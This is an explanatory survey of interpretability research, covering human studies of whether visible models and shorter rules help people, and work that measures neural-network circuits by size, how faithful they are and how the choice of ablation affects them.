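Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had expected visibility to help people catch mistakes, and they suggest two reasons why it did the opposite. One is information overload. People may not notice that a one-bedroom apartment has three bathrooms when the screen is full of numbers. The other is anchoring, the tendency for an estimate to stay near a number a person has just seen. In the first two experiments, participants gave their own estimate while their guess at the model's price was still on the screen. People who could simulate the model well had guessed a price that was too high for the apartment. People who couldn't see inside the model often assumed that it would account for the odd layout, so they had guessed a lower price and anchored on that.

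In the third experiment, the number on the screen was the participant's own first estimate, and participants had already looked at each apartment once without a model. Both reasons would lead us to expect less harm from a visible formula in this setup, and the experiment found none.

The fourth experiment, with 800 people, removed the step of guessing the model's price and used only the two-feature model. Half of the participants saw a warning when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, with a request to take this into account. Their average estimates for two made-up apartments, each with one bedroom and three bathrooms, were:

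| Apartment | Visible, no warning | Hidden, no warning | Visible, warning | Hidden, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 726 square feet (model: $1.5 million) | $1.43 million | $1.32 million | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |
| 350 square feet (model: $1.1 million) | $1.03 million | $0.92 million | $0.89 million | $0.84 million |

Without the warning, people again corrected the model by about $110,000 less for each apartment if they could see the formula. With the warning, the gap disappeared for the larger apartment and was no longer significant for the smaller one. The warning reduced the estimates by more than hiding the formula did, even though it added text to the screen.

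These results fit the idea that people with a visible formula overlook the odd layout, but "overload" may be the wrong name for it. The formula in this experiment has only two multipliers and a constant, and in the first experiment, people who saw eight terms gave estimates that were further, on average, from the model's mistaken price than people who saw two. A short, sensible-looking calculation may instead make a price seem justified, so people don't check the apartment. The experiments did not record where people looked or what they were thinking, so they don't show which account is right.

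The participants were laypeople, and the model was a linear one for a single neighbourhood. An estate agent might spot a third bathroom at once. Seeing the formula also helped the researchers, who used the price it assigned to a bathroom to find apartments that the model would misprice. So a small visible model can be easy to debug for someone looking for errors, even if someone who is just trying to price an apartment doesn't notice them.

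### Which rules people find convincing

In the apartment experiments, people had to use a model's output. Fürnkranz and colleagues instead asked people which of two rules they found more believable. They call one model more plausible than another if people are more likely to accept it, and more comprehensible if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases, which is close to simulatability. A model that always predicts the most common outcome, like "always approve" for the lender, is as comprehensible as a model can be, but few people would accept it as an explanation.

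Two of their rules about mushrooms show how this can matter even when accuracy is the same. On a standard dataset, the rule "if the odour is foul, the mushroom is poisonous" covers 2,160 mushrooms, all of them poisonous. Another rule has five conditions: a white veil, closely spaced gills, no bruising, a single ring, and a silky stalk above the ring. It covers 2,192 mushrooms, also all poisonous. Counting conditions would favour the first rule, but Fürnkranz and colleagues thought rules like the second looked more convincing.

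To find out what other people thought, they ran five online experiments with 390 participants in the United States, Britain and Canada, who gave 2,958 judgments. The rules came from four domains that participants would understand but probably couldn't check from their own knowledge. The first experiment, on rule length, used 1,002 of these judgments. Participants saw pairs of rules with similar accuracy and coverage but usually different lengths, and said which was more plausible and how strongly they preferred it. The table gives the correlation (Kendall's τ) between length and plausibility, which is positive if people tended to prefer the longer rule. The last column is from a second experiment, described below.

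| What the rules predict | Pairs | Judgments | Correlation | Correlation after a check on "and" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a mushroom is poisonous | 10 | 250 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Quality of living in a city | 36 | 184 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Traffic accidents in a country | 80 | 408 | 0.05 | n/a |
| Ratings of a film | 32 | 160 | −0.01 | n/a |

Only the correlations for mushrooms and the first one for cities are significant. Shorter rules had no advantage in any domain. The evidence for a preference for longer rules is weaker than the p-values indicate, because the analysis treats every judgment as independent although many participants gave several. The strongest result comes from only ten pairs of rules, so it could be specific to those pairs.

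### Biases that could favour longer rules

People may prefer longer rules for bad reasons, one of which could be the conjunction fallacy. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this fallacy in 1983 by describing a woman called Linda, a bright philosophy graduate concerned with social justice. About 85% of participants thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This can't be right, since every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. The added detail seems to fit Linda better, and people judge probability by that fit.

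Adding a condition to a rule is slightly different, however. It can't increase the number of cases the rule covers, but it can increase the share of those cases that the rule gets right. Someone who finds the longer rule more convincing therefore hasn't necessarily made a logical error. But the word "and" can lead people to think, wrongly, that the longer rule covers more cases, because in ordinary English "friends and colleagues" at a party includes friends who are not colleagues.

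In their second experiment, Fürnkranz and colleagues added test questions in which one rule had conditions that could not all be true together, so that only people who read "and" strictly would answer correctly. Among those who passed, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities but remained for mushrooms. Misreading "and" may thus explain part of the preference. But the share of people who failed the initial test rose from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms, so those who remained may have differed from the others in more than how they read "and".

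A single highly relevant property may be enough to make a rule convincing, which would give longer rules another advantage because they have more chances to include one. In a further experiment, participants rated how relevant individual properties of mushrooms were to whether a mushroom is poisonous. A rule's plausibility rose with the relevance of its most relevant property (a correlation of 0.27) but fell slightly with the average relevance of its properties (−0.11). For rules about cities, both correlations were about 0.3.

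Fürnkranz and colleagues also mention a bias that would favour shorter rules. In the weak evidence effect, evidence that slightly supports a conclusion makes people less confident in that conclusion. For example, participants in a forensic science study became less convinced of the accused's guilt after receiving weak evidence for it. A weak extra condition could similarly make a rule less believable, though the experiments on rules did not test this.

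Readers can also give too little weight to how much data supports a rule. For the films, one group learned how many films each rule covered and what share of them it got right. They rated rules as more plausible when that share was higher, but the number of films made no significant difference. In one pair, "English-language films are bad" was right about 518 of 995 films, or 52%, and "English-language films released in 2010 are bad" was right about 29 of 55, or 53%. With 55 films, chance alone could easily move the percentage by six or seven points, so a one-point difference is too small to favor the longer rule. Longer rules tend to cover fewer cases and fit them more closely, so people who look only at the percentage will tend to choose them.

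### Simple causes and complicated ones

The psychologist Tania Lombrozo (2007) also found a preference for simplicity, in a different kind of experiment. She described aliens with two symptoms, which either a single disease or two separate diseases could explain. People generally chose the single disease, and to some extent they still preferred it when they had figures showing that the pair was more likely. To take invented figures, suppose 1 alien in 100 has the single disease and 1 in 5 has each of the others, independently. Then 1 alien in 25 has the pair, which makes it four times as likely as the single disease. People needed disproportionately strong evidence of this kind before they would choose the more complicated explanation, so a preference for short explanations can also be a bias.

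What people count also differs from the usual measures of explanation size. Michael Pacer and Lombrozo (2017) found that people prefer explanations with fewer unexplained causes, rather than fewer causes in total. If one disease leads to a second and the two produce the symptoms, the explanation contains two causes but leaves only one unexplained. An explanation with two unrelated diseases would have the same number of nodes.

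The preference can reverse with everyday explanations. Jeffrey Zemla and colleagues (2017) asked participants to rate answers to real questions, taken from websites that included a forum where people ask for simple explanations. Participants preferred explanations that gave more causes. The researchers suggest that people want enough causes to make the outcome seem inevitable. Both explanations of the aliens' symptoms were already complete, so an additional cause added nothing.

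Prior knowledge of a subject may also affect whether people find larger or smaller models easier to understand. Hiva Allahyari and Niklas Lavesson (2011) asked 100 students to compare how understandable models were. According to Fürnkranz and colleagues, the students found larger models more understandable for labour agreements, which they were likely to know something about, and smaller models more understandable for prescribing contact lenses, which was unfamiliar. Allahyari and Lavesson suggest that the extra steps and attributes may have helped people follow the decisions about labour. Two datasets are too few to establish that knowledge was the cause, and a student who calls a model understandable might still apply it wrongly.

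### When readers are right to want more

Experts have also rejected explanations for being too short. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite a 1993 paper by Igor Kononenko in which doctors found a decision tree's rules too short and preferred a model that listed every attribute of the patient with its weight for or against the diagnosis. In a later study of heart disease, medical experts found rules more plausible when researchers added "supporting factors", attributes that differ between sick and healthy patients but that the rule does not need.

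These doctors may have been biased, but they also had a use for the additional facts. The rule "an animal with a trunk is an elephant" is enough to identify elephants, but it leaves out that they are large and grey and have tusks. A doctor who knows the other signs of a disease can notice when a patient has the one sign in the rule and none of the rest. Knowing other signs would similarly help someone who applies the short mushroom rule with a blocked nose.

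A short explanation can also be inadequate because it leaves out part of the reason. Suppose the lender refuses an applicant who has a high income but neither a clean repayment record nor a guarantor, and gives the reason as "no guarantor". The applicant objects that this can't be the whole reason, because the lender approved a friend with the same income and no guarantor. The applicant is right, because the friend had a clean repayment record. A later section covers explanations that mislead in this way.

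Kulesza and colleagues' experiment with a music recommender supports fuller explanations with evidence about understanding rather than preference. Completeness helped participants understand the system accurately more than truthfulness did, and they did not consider the fuller explanations a waste of effort. However, they lost trust in explanations that were too inaccurate. The study was small, and its results concern a system that people use repeatedly and therefore have a reason to understand.

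A preference for longer explanations could reflect a bias toward length or a reasonable demand for completeness. To tell which, an experiment could lengthen the same short explanation in two ways, by adding a cause it had left out or by adding true conditions that make no difference to the model's output. People who care about completeness should prefer only the first version to the original, while people who are impressed by length should prefer both.

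The experiments on rules come close to the second kind of addition, since the longer rule in a pair was about as accurate as the shorter one and covered about as many cases. People still preferred the longer rule in two domains, which suggests that length or detail can persuade without improving predictions. But participants could not check these rules about the world, and they might have valued the extra conditions as information about mushrooms or cities. The apartment experiments had a right answer, and the shortest explanation was the easiest to simulate but did not make people better at noticing that it left out bedrooms.

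## Experiments that score models by circuit size

Researchers who extract circuits from neural networks usually count the parts instead of testing readers.

### Faithful, complete and minimal

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced three tests that later studies still use. The paper studied how GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, completes sentences in which one of two people gives the other something. If Mary and John go to a shop and the text continues "John gave a drink to", the right answer is "Mary". The model's score is its logit for "Mary" minus its logit for "John". A logit is the number a model computes for each possible next token before converting these numbers into probabilities. The whole model's average score was 3.56.

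Their circuit has 26 heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, some steer attention away from it, and some copy the remaining name to the output. Write *F*(*M*) for the model's score, *F*(*C*) for the circuit's, and *C* ∖ *K* for the circuit after the researchers also ablate a group *K* of its heads. The three tests are:

- **Faithfulness:** the gap |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| is small.
- **Completeness:** the gap |*F*(*M* ∖ *K*) − *F*(*C* ∖ *K*)| stays small for every group *K*.
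- **Minimality:** for every head in the circuit there is some group *K* such that, with *K* already gone, removing that head changes the circuit's score substantially.

The circuit's gap was 0.46, so it kept 87% of the model's score.

Requiring a circuit to be complete can make it larger. Suppose a model runs two identical sub-circuits in parallel, and either is enough for the right answer. A circuit containing only one of them is perfectly faithful and half the size of the pair. But if researchers ablate that one, nothing is left of the circuit, while the model still gets the right answer from the other copy. A complete circuit therefore has to include both. GPT-2 small has this kind of redundancy. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three heads that normally copy the name, the score fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. Their circuit includes eight of these backup heads.

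Wang and colleagues also tried a circuit of 13 heads without the backups. Its gap was only 0.1, so it was both smaller and more faithful than the circuit of 26. Ablating random groups or whole classes of heads showed that the smaller circuit was incomplete, while the larger one passed those checks. But the larger circuit failed a harder check, a search for the most damaging group *K*, which found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's full score. The 13-head circuit did about as badly. Every head in the larger circuit passed the minimality test, but for some the change was only about 1% of the model's score, and counting heads gives these the same weight as the rest.

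### Training for small circuits

Wang and colleagues looked for a circuit in a finished model. Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, changed the training so that the circuits would be small to begin with. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Train a transformer on Python code. After every update, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The share of weights that survive shrinks over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models.
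2. Write 20 tasks that each offer two continuations. In one, the model has to choose between a single and a double quotation mark. In another, it has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string.
3. For each task, learn an on-off switch for every node, with a penalty on the number left on. Turning a node off means mean ablation, with the average over the training data.
4. Keep the smallest circuit that reaches a loss of 0.15. This corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer.
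5. Count the edges in each circuit and take the geometric mean over the 20 tasks, which is the 20th root of the product of the counts.

The geometric mean keeps one huge circuit from dominating the score, but it can also hide that circuit. For example, nineteen circuits of 10 edges and one of 10,000 have a geometric mean of about 14. The edge counts are also only upper limits on the size of the smallest possible circuits, because the search penalises nodes rather than edges and often leaves in nodes that a researcher can remove by hand.

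At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model (one without the sparsity constraint) that predicted code equally well. When Gao and colleagues ablated only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed, so the parts they had counted were necessary as well as sufficient.

The sparse models that yield small circuits need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than dense models of similar ability. With the total number of weights fixed, allowing fewer nonzero weights made circuits smaller but predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights had smaller circuits and better predictions, but Gao and colleagues report difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the model interpretable. Training for longer improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

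A second measure in the same paper sometimes conflicted with circuit size. Gao and colleagues tested whether each node in a circuit could work as a switch with two values. If it can't, an explanation has to cover how strongly the node is active as well as when. Allowing fewer nonzero weights reduced the number of edges, but it also generally made nodes harder to replace with switches, so the smaller circuits tended to have nodes that needed more explanation.

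Gao and colleagues write that circuit size is "only a proxy for interpretability", so they also studied three circuits by hand. They picked ones that looked simple and spent about a day on each.

### Edges in the circuit and edges around it

The circuit that closes a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges and works in two steps. In the first, one neuron activates at any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. In the second, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines the prediction.

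The neurons and attention channels in this circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The other 32 are unimportant for this task but may matter for other code. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could understand these parts without reference to the task, since 41 edges is still manageable.

A second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text, then checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. The next section covers the mistakes that Gao and colleagues predicted from this. The circuit has 7 nodes and 4 edges, fewer than half as many edges as the string circuit. Yet Gao and colleagues call this the more complex task, and they are "reasonably confident" in their account of it, whereas they were "confident" in their account of the string circuit.

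Part of the explanation is that the researchers simplified the bracket circuit by hand, removing components that seemed redundant and rescaling others to compensate. The remaining parts have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and parts left out of the description have another 1,217. A reader has to learn only 4 edges to know what the circuit does on bracket questions, but would have to account for hundreds to know what its parts do in general.

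### Rewriting the weights of a finished model

Since sparse training takes so much compute, some researchers have looked for sparse structure in existing models. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang et al., 2026) approximates a weight matrix *W* by a product *AB* of two matrices that are partly or mostly zeros. Each column of *A*, together with the matching row of *B*, forms a unit that reads from some of the layer's inputs and writes to some of its outputs. Yan and colleagues then look for the units a task needs, and count both those units and their edges, which are the nonzero weights in them.

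They compared their method with transcoders, which are small networks trained to imitate a layer with sparse features, and with a modified version of the parameter decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues. All the replacements had nearly the same effect on the model's loss. In GPT-2 small and in newer models of up to 27 billion parameters, their method generally needed fewer edges to reach the same performance on a task, and it used less than 1% as much data.

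One of their controls shows how much an edge count depends on the way a layer is written down. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, also splits a matrix into units that read and write, but each unit connects to almost every input and output. In the GPT-2 small layer they tested, which has 3,072 inputs and 768 outputs, one unit counts as up to 3,840 edges. Circuits made of these units needed more edges than the sparse ones, even though the decomposition reproduces the matrix exactly and so leaves the layer's function unchanged.

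Yan and colleagues also rewrote all 48 weight matrices in the body of GPT-2 small and compared the result with a model trained to be sparse from the start. Both had about 27 million nonzero weights and almost the same loss (3.44 and 3.45). Rewriting took 21 million tokens, while training the sparse model took 2.9 billion. Circuit sizes were broadly similar on two tasks. On the other two, ablating the circuit in the model trained to be sparse hardly hurt its performance, or even improved it, so the search had missed parts that matter. The comparison doesn't test sparse training at its best, because about a third of that model's weights were nonzero, compared with 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues.

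### Fewer weights but more nodes

The least compute-intensive way to get a sparse model is to delete the least important weights of a trained one, then train it a little more to recover accuracy. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) did this with DeiT-III, a transformer that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, and extracted a circuit for each of 100 classes. The circuit for "American alligator", for example, is a set of nodes that reproduces the model's decisions about whether a photograph shows one.

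| Average circuit | Original model | 70% of weights deleted | 90% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, as a share of all weights in the original model | 22.8% | 7.3% | 2.5% |
| Weights, as a share of those that survive | 22.8% | 24.2% | 24.9% |
| Nodes, as a share of all nodes | 15.0% | 15.8% | 15.8% |

The first row follows from the second and the share of weights deleted. The number of weights in the circuits fell by factors of about 3 and 9, but only because the number in the whole model fell by about the same factors. The circuits gained a few nodes. In the four pruned models that Zhang compared in most detail, the share of nodes in the circuit rose by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points, or roughly 420 to 620 nodes out of 74,160.

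These node counts are comparable only because Zhang held fidelity equal, which took some care. Simple agreement between circuit and model is a poor measure when the model rarely predicts a class. Suppose a heavily pruned model finds an alligator in only 20 of 100 photographs. A circuit that always answers "no" agrees with it 80% of the time, much as "always approve" agreed with the loan model. Zhang used Cohen's kappa instead:

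κ = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

For the circuit that always answers "no", chance agreement is also 80%, so κ is zero. For each class, Zhang found the model whose circuit had the lowest κ, then trimmed the other models' circuits, least important nodes first, to the smallest size that still reached that value. The lowest κ averaged 0.69 across classes. If Zhang had used simple agreement instead of κ, the circuits in the models with 90% of weights deleted would have looked smaller than the original model's, though not by a statistically clear margin.

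A second correction concerns LayerNorm, a step in each layer that divides the activations by their overall scale. If ablation halves that scale, LayerNorm divides by half as much, which doubles the remaining activations. A few nodes can then make up for the missing ones in a way they couldn't in the full model. Zhang prevented this by never letting LayerNorm divide by less than it does in the full model on the same image. Without this limit, average κ fell from 0.78 to 0.63 for the original model's circuits but barely changed for the models with 90% of weights deleted, so the comparison would have favoured the pruned models.

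The order of the training images also affected the result. When the circuit search was given all the images of the class first, one pruned model's circuits were 6.1 points larger than the original's. With shuffled images, the difference was 1.5 points. The absolute sizes are loose upper limits. On a subset of classes, training the original model's circuits with a heavier penalty reached the same κ with about 7 points fewer nodes than trimming did. That gap is several times the difference between the original and pruned models, so the comparison depends on the sizes being overestimated by about the same amount for each. They were in the cases Zhang checked, and the pruned models' circuits did not have clearly fewer nodes than the original's under any setting.

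The circuits do contain weights that matter to their classes. Zhang deleted 70% of the model's weights without retraining, then restored only those in a class's original circuit. This undid 93% of the damage to that class, while restoring equally many weights from other classes' circuits or from random nodes undid at most 42%. Classes with larger circuits also tended to lose more accuracy when Zhang deleted 90% of the weights, with correlations of about 0.4. Circuit size can therefore reveal useful things about a model, such as which classes are fragile, whether or not it measures how readable the model is.

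The factor of 16 that Gao and colleagues report compares numbers of edges, so some of it might likewise come from the sparse model having fewer edges everywhere. That probably doesn't explain all of it, since the circuits they studied by hand also had few nodes. Zhang suggests that sparse training makes a network organise its computation around the few connections available, whereas pruning removes connections from a computation already organised some other way. Training the same vision transformer to be sparse from the start would test this.

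### The choice of ablation

Every circuit in this section depends on what the researchers put in place of the parts they removed. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two ablated in the same way. They then tested the circuit of Wang and colleagues again under different choices:

- Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the share of the model's score that the circuit kept.
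- Replacing activations with values from another sentence, instead of an average, tended to lower it.
- Ablating at every position in the sentence, instead of only where the circuit doesn't claim a role, also lowered it.

The original figure was 87%. Some combinations gave more than 100%, meaning the circuit scored the right name further above the wrong one than the full model did. Others gave less than 0%, meaning the circuit scored the wrong name higher. The combination closest to Wang and colleagues' claim, which used edges and specific positions, had a median well above 100%.

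A circuit's percentage score also depends on how results are averaged across sentences. Suppose the model scores 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, and the circuit scores 2 on both. Comparing the totals gives 4/5, or 80%. Averaging the two percentages, 50% and 200%, gives 125%. Wang and colleagues used the first method. Miller and colleagues found that the second gave substantially higher figures, and that results for single sentences varied widely. An average close to 100% can therefore include sentences on which the circuit scores far above the model and others on which it scores far below.

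The smallest circuit can depend on the ablation method even when the model's algorithm is fully known. Miller and colleagues tested this on tiny transformers that other researchers had compiled from written programs. One of them computes the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its edges carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the edge has to be in the circuit. Resampling replaces it with an identical value from another input, so the edge can be left out. Which method is right depends on whether tracking position counts as part of the task.

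Gao and colleagues had the same problem with the task about sets and strings. They first tried swapping activations between two versions of a program that differed only in the variable's type. This made good scores much easier to reach, but the circuits were unsatisfying. Both versions used the same variable name, so the swap left the name intact and the circuit could omit the parts that copy it. Mean ablation removes the name, so the circuit has to include those parts. Methods that let a circuit use information from outside it tend to make the circuit look smaller.

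### A task without a small circuit

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input. If a dozen lines pair pleasant sentences with "foo" and unpleasant ones with "bar", the model can label a new sentence correctly. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced this ability in three language models of three to four billion parameters. (Neither author worked on the sparse transformers of Gao and colleagues.)

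Their account of the mechanism is short. Some heads store the class of each example sentence at the position of its label. When the new sentence arrives, "reader heads" attend to labels whose stored class matches that of the sentence and copy those labels towards the output. "Brake heads" suppress the most recent label, because the reader heads give it too much weight. Another signal turns this lookup on when a label has appeared more than once.

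The number of heads involved is large. Gao and Gao measured the model's margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. At the final position of the input, they kept chosen heads and gave every other head its output from a different input. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, calculated from the changes they report:

| Heads kept | Margin, ordinary nonsense labels | Margin, rarer nonsense labels |
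|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| 79 heads from the account | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Random set of about the same size | −0.10 | 0.16 |
| 189 heads from the account | 1.44 | 2.40 |

Gao and Gao say that the 79 heads keep about 60% of the margin for both kinds of label, but these figures give 59% for the rarer labels and 49% for the others. The set of 189 heads includes more reader and brake heads, which they identified later from prompts that used meaningful words as labels.

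The 189-head circuit does the task more than twice as well as the model. It passes a test that requires only a certain level of performance, which the 79-head circuit may not. But the faithfulness test of Wang and colleagues measures how far a circuit's score is from the model's in either direction, and on that test the 79-head circuit is closer to the model. Many of the heads that the larger circuit leaves out normally suppress the correct answer, so omitting them improves performance but makes the circuit a less accurate description of the model.

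The choice of ablation could have changed the conclusion. When Gao and Gao kept only 67 of the 79 heads and replaced the rest with their averages over ordinary text, the result was no better than keeping a random set of heads or none. They attribute this to later layers receiving inputs so far from normal that the test could no longer separate good circuits from bad ones. The test also leaves every earlier position intact, so it covers how the model uses the stored classes but not how it stores them.

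So many heads are needed partly because each adds little. No head in Qwen3-4B directly adds more than 0.2 to the margin, so a margin of 1.3 needs at least seven. When the researchers replaced the new sentence with one of the other class, it took 14 heads to account for half of the resulting change and 46 to account for 80%. Gao and Gao also removed 17 of 20 reader heads and amplified the other three fourfold. This recovered about half of the loss for one kind of label and much less for the other, and amplifying them eightfold made the results worse. Limited strength is therefore not the only reason, and the removed heads must have carried information that the other three lacked.

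Removing any single head reduces performance by at most 0.14, so none is necessary while the others are present. Gao and Gao therefore describe what each population of heads does as a group instead of reporting a minimal circuit. They did not run Wang and colleagues' minimality test, in which a head can count as necessary once its substitutes are removed.

The size of these explanations depends on whether one counts attention heads or the roles they play. Wang and colleagues sorted their 26 heads into seven classes, and Gao and Gao also name seven kinds of head. The two explanations are therefore the same size when counted in roles, but Gao and Gao's is three to seven times larger when counted in heads. A reader needs the roles to understand the model's method, and needs the individual heads to edit the model or to check that no head in a group also does something else.

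### Explaining one weight at a time

The experiments so far each measure a model on a chosen task, and a part that looks simple on one task may do other things on others. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked instead whether single weights have a short description that holds across all the kinds of text a model was trained on.

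The researchers set one weight to zero and recorded where in a large body of text the model's predictions changed most. A language model read those passages and wrote up to 100 short Python functions, each meant to identify where the weight matters. To test a function, the researchers switched the weight back on only at the places the function picked out. Doing so had to recover at least 75% of the lost performance, and switching the weight on everywhere else had to recover at most 25%. The function could pick out no more than half of the text, which ruled out functions that simply selected all of it.

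For one weight in the sparse model of Gao and colleagues, the function picks out the words "import" and "from". It recovered all of the lost performance, and the rest of the text recovered none. Across a sample of nonzero weights, the share with a successful description was:

| Model | On the text used to write the description | Reliably, on ten new samples of text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, from Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 15.0% |
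| Sparse, from Jacob Drori's replication | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense, from Drori's replication | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models give the cleanest comparison because they share an architecture and training data. The sparse one had about six times as many weights with a reliable description. This result supports sparse training, using a measure that doesn't count parts. It also shows why testing on new text matters, since almost all of the apparent successes in the dense models disappeared there.

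Most nonzero weights in the sparse models still had no reliable description. About a quarter of the weights with the largest effect on predictions had one, a higher share than for nonzero weights overall. If the edges of a nine-edge circuit were typical of that group, only about two would have a description that holds in general. The true share could be higher, since the functions mostly test one word or its neighbours and can't express ideas such as "this phrase refers to a person". The choice of language model also changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, but the sparse models still had the higher rates.

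In the sparse model of Gao and colleagues, one neuron is active mainly on numbers, so a reader might call it a digit detector and count it as one node. That label leaves out the differences among the neuron's nine nonzero input weights, some of which are described as mattering for one-digit numbers and others for two-digit or three-digit ones. Even these descriptions cover only when a weight matters. Someone who knows that a weight matters at the word "import" still doesn't know which predictions it makes more likely there, or why.

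## Tests of whether small explanations still match the model on new inputs

A demanding test of a small circuit is to use it to predict the full model's behavior on inputs that were not used to find it. Gao and colleagues ran this test on the circuit that determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two.

### Two predictions from a bracket circuit

In this invented example, the circuit's signal for open brackets is 1 at each open bracket and 0 at every other token, and the circuit calls for two closing brackets if the average signal exceeds 0.075:

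| Text so far | Open brackets | Tokens | Average | Circuit's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | One | One |
| Nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | Two | Two |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One | Two |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 25 | 0.08 | Two | One |

Gao and colleagues predicted the mistakes in the last two rows. They tested both kinds of input on the full model, with nothing ablated, and it made both mistakes. Its errors on long lists closely followed the strength of the averaged signal. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, although the circuit came from a sparse model.

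This is good evidence for the circuit because the predictions could easily have been wrong. It was easy to guess that a small model would struggle with long lists, but not that its errors would follow one particular signal. However, this is only one circuit, and the researchers picked it because it looked simple. The predictions also depended on knowing that the circuit takes an average, which can't be learned from its count of four edges.

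Gao and colleagues say their circuits fail a stricter test called causal scrubbing. To pass, a circuit must perform as well when an irrelevant node's value is replaced with any value the node takes on ordinary text, whereas mean ablation tries only the average. They argue that mean ablation is acceptable because pushing a network into an unusual state should hurt its performance much more often than it helps. That is plausible for a circuit someone picked in advance, but a search through a huge number of possible circuits can find the exceptions where the unusual state helps.

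### A replication with misleading circuits

In February 2026, Jacob Drori reported a replication that found such exceptions. Drori trained sparse and dense models on simple stories and extracted circuits for three tasks: choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, choosing "him" or "her" in a sentence with two names, and choosing between a full stop and a question mark.

The original result mostly held. On the two pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same task loss. On the punctuation task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable. Drori then checked in four ways whether they were faithful.

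Drori first tested the search on a nonsense task, in which the right answer was "is" for a male name and "when" for a female name. There was no reason for a model to learn this rule, but the search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the "right" word a typical probability above 95%. The real task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss. It is somewhat reassuring that the nonsense circuit was larger, but a researcher who saw only a 30-node circuit with a low loss might have taken it for a real explanation.

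The second check, of attention, showed that the circuit for the first pronoun task omitted a step that the full model performs. In the full model, one head finds the name by attending strongly to it. The circuit kept that head but dropped everything that directs its attention, so the head attended equally to every word. The circuit still worked because its remaining nodes responded strongly to names and hardly at all to other words.

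Third, some nodes had a different meaning in the circuit than in the full model. One node was negative on female names when the circuit ran alone, but positive on male names in the full model. Another separated questions from statements in the circuit but not in the full model. Labels based only on how these nodes behaved in the circuit would have been wrong for the full model.

The last check used new inputs. A typical prompt for the second task was "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". In the prompts Drori used to find circuits, one name was always male and the other female, so matching the first name's gender and choosing the opposite of the second name's gender both gave the right pronoun.

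| First name | Second name | Match the first name | Opposite of the second name | Used to find circuits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leo | Mia | him | him | Yes |
| Mia | Leo | her | her | Yes |
| Leo | Jose | him | her | No |
| Mia | Rita | her | him | No |

The second rule would give the right pronoun almost no probability on same-gender prompts. The full model was right on 81% of those prompts and 89% of opposite-gender prompts, so it could not have been using that rule. Drori ran the search 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of those 77 circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability on same-gender prompts, as the second rule would. Preferring sparse rules could not have prevented this, since each rule depends on one name.

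Drori adopted zero ablation early on because it usually gave much smaller circuits than mean ablation. In hindsight, Drori thought mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, even though the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name would then have had about 100 nodes.

### How a search finds circuits the model does not use

Adding up what individual nodes contribute helps explain the nonsense result. Suppose four nodes affect how strongly a model favours "is" over "when". On male names they contribute +2, −2, +1 and −1, and on female names the same amounts with the signs reversed. The full model has no preference because the contributions cancel. If we delete the second and fourth nodes, the remaining two contribute a total of +3 on male names and −3 on female names. The resulting circuit does the nonsense task perfectly, even though its nodes contribute the same amounts as they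 did in the full model.

A search can choose among a huge number of such deletions. Even in a model with only 1,000 nodes, there are about 10^57 ways to keep 30 of them, so recording which ones a circuit keeps takes about 190 bits. Drori's first pronoun task used ten names, and the answer depended only on the name, so a complete list of answers takes ten bits. By the reasoning behind the Occam bound, if a circuit takes 190 bits to pick out, its fit to ten answers is almost no evidence for it. Drori also cites earlier work in which a similar search of networks with random weights found subnetworks that did well on vision tasks.

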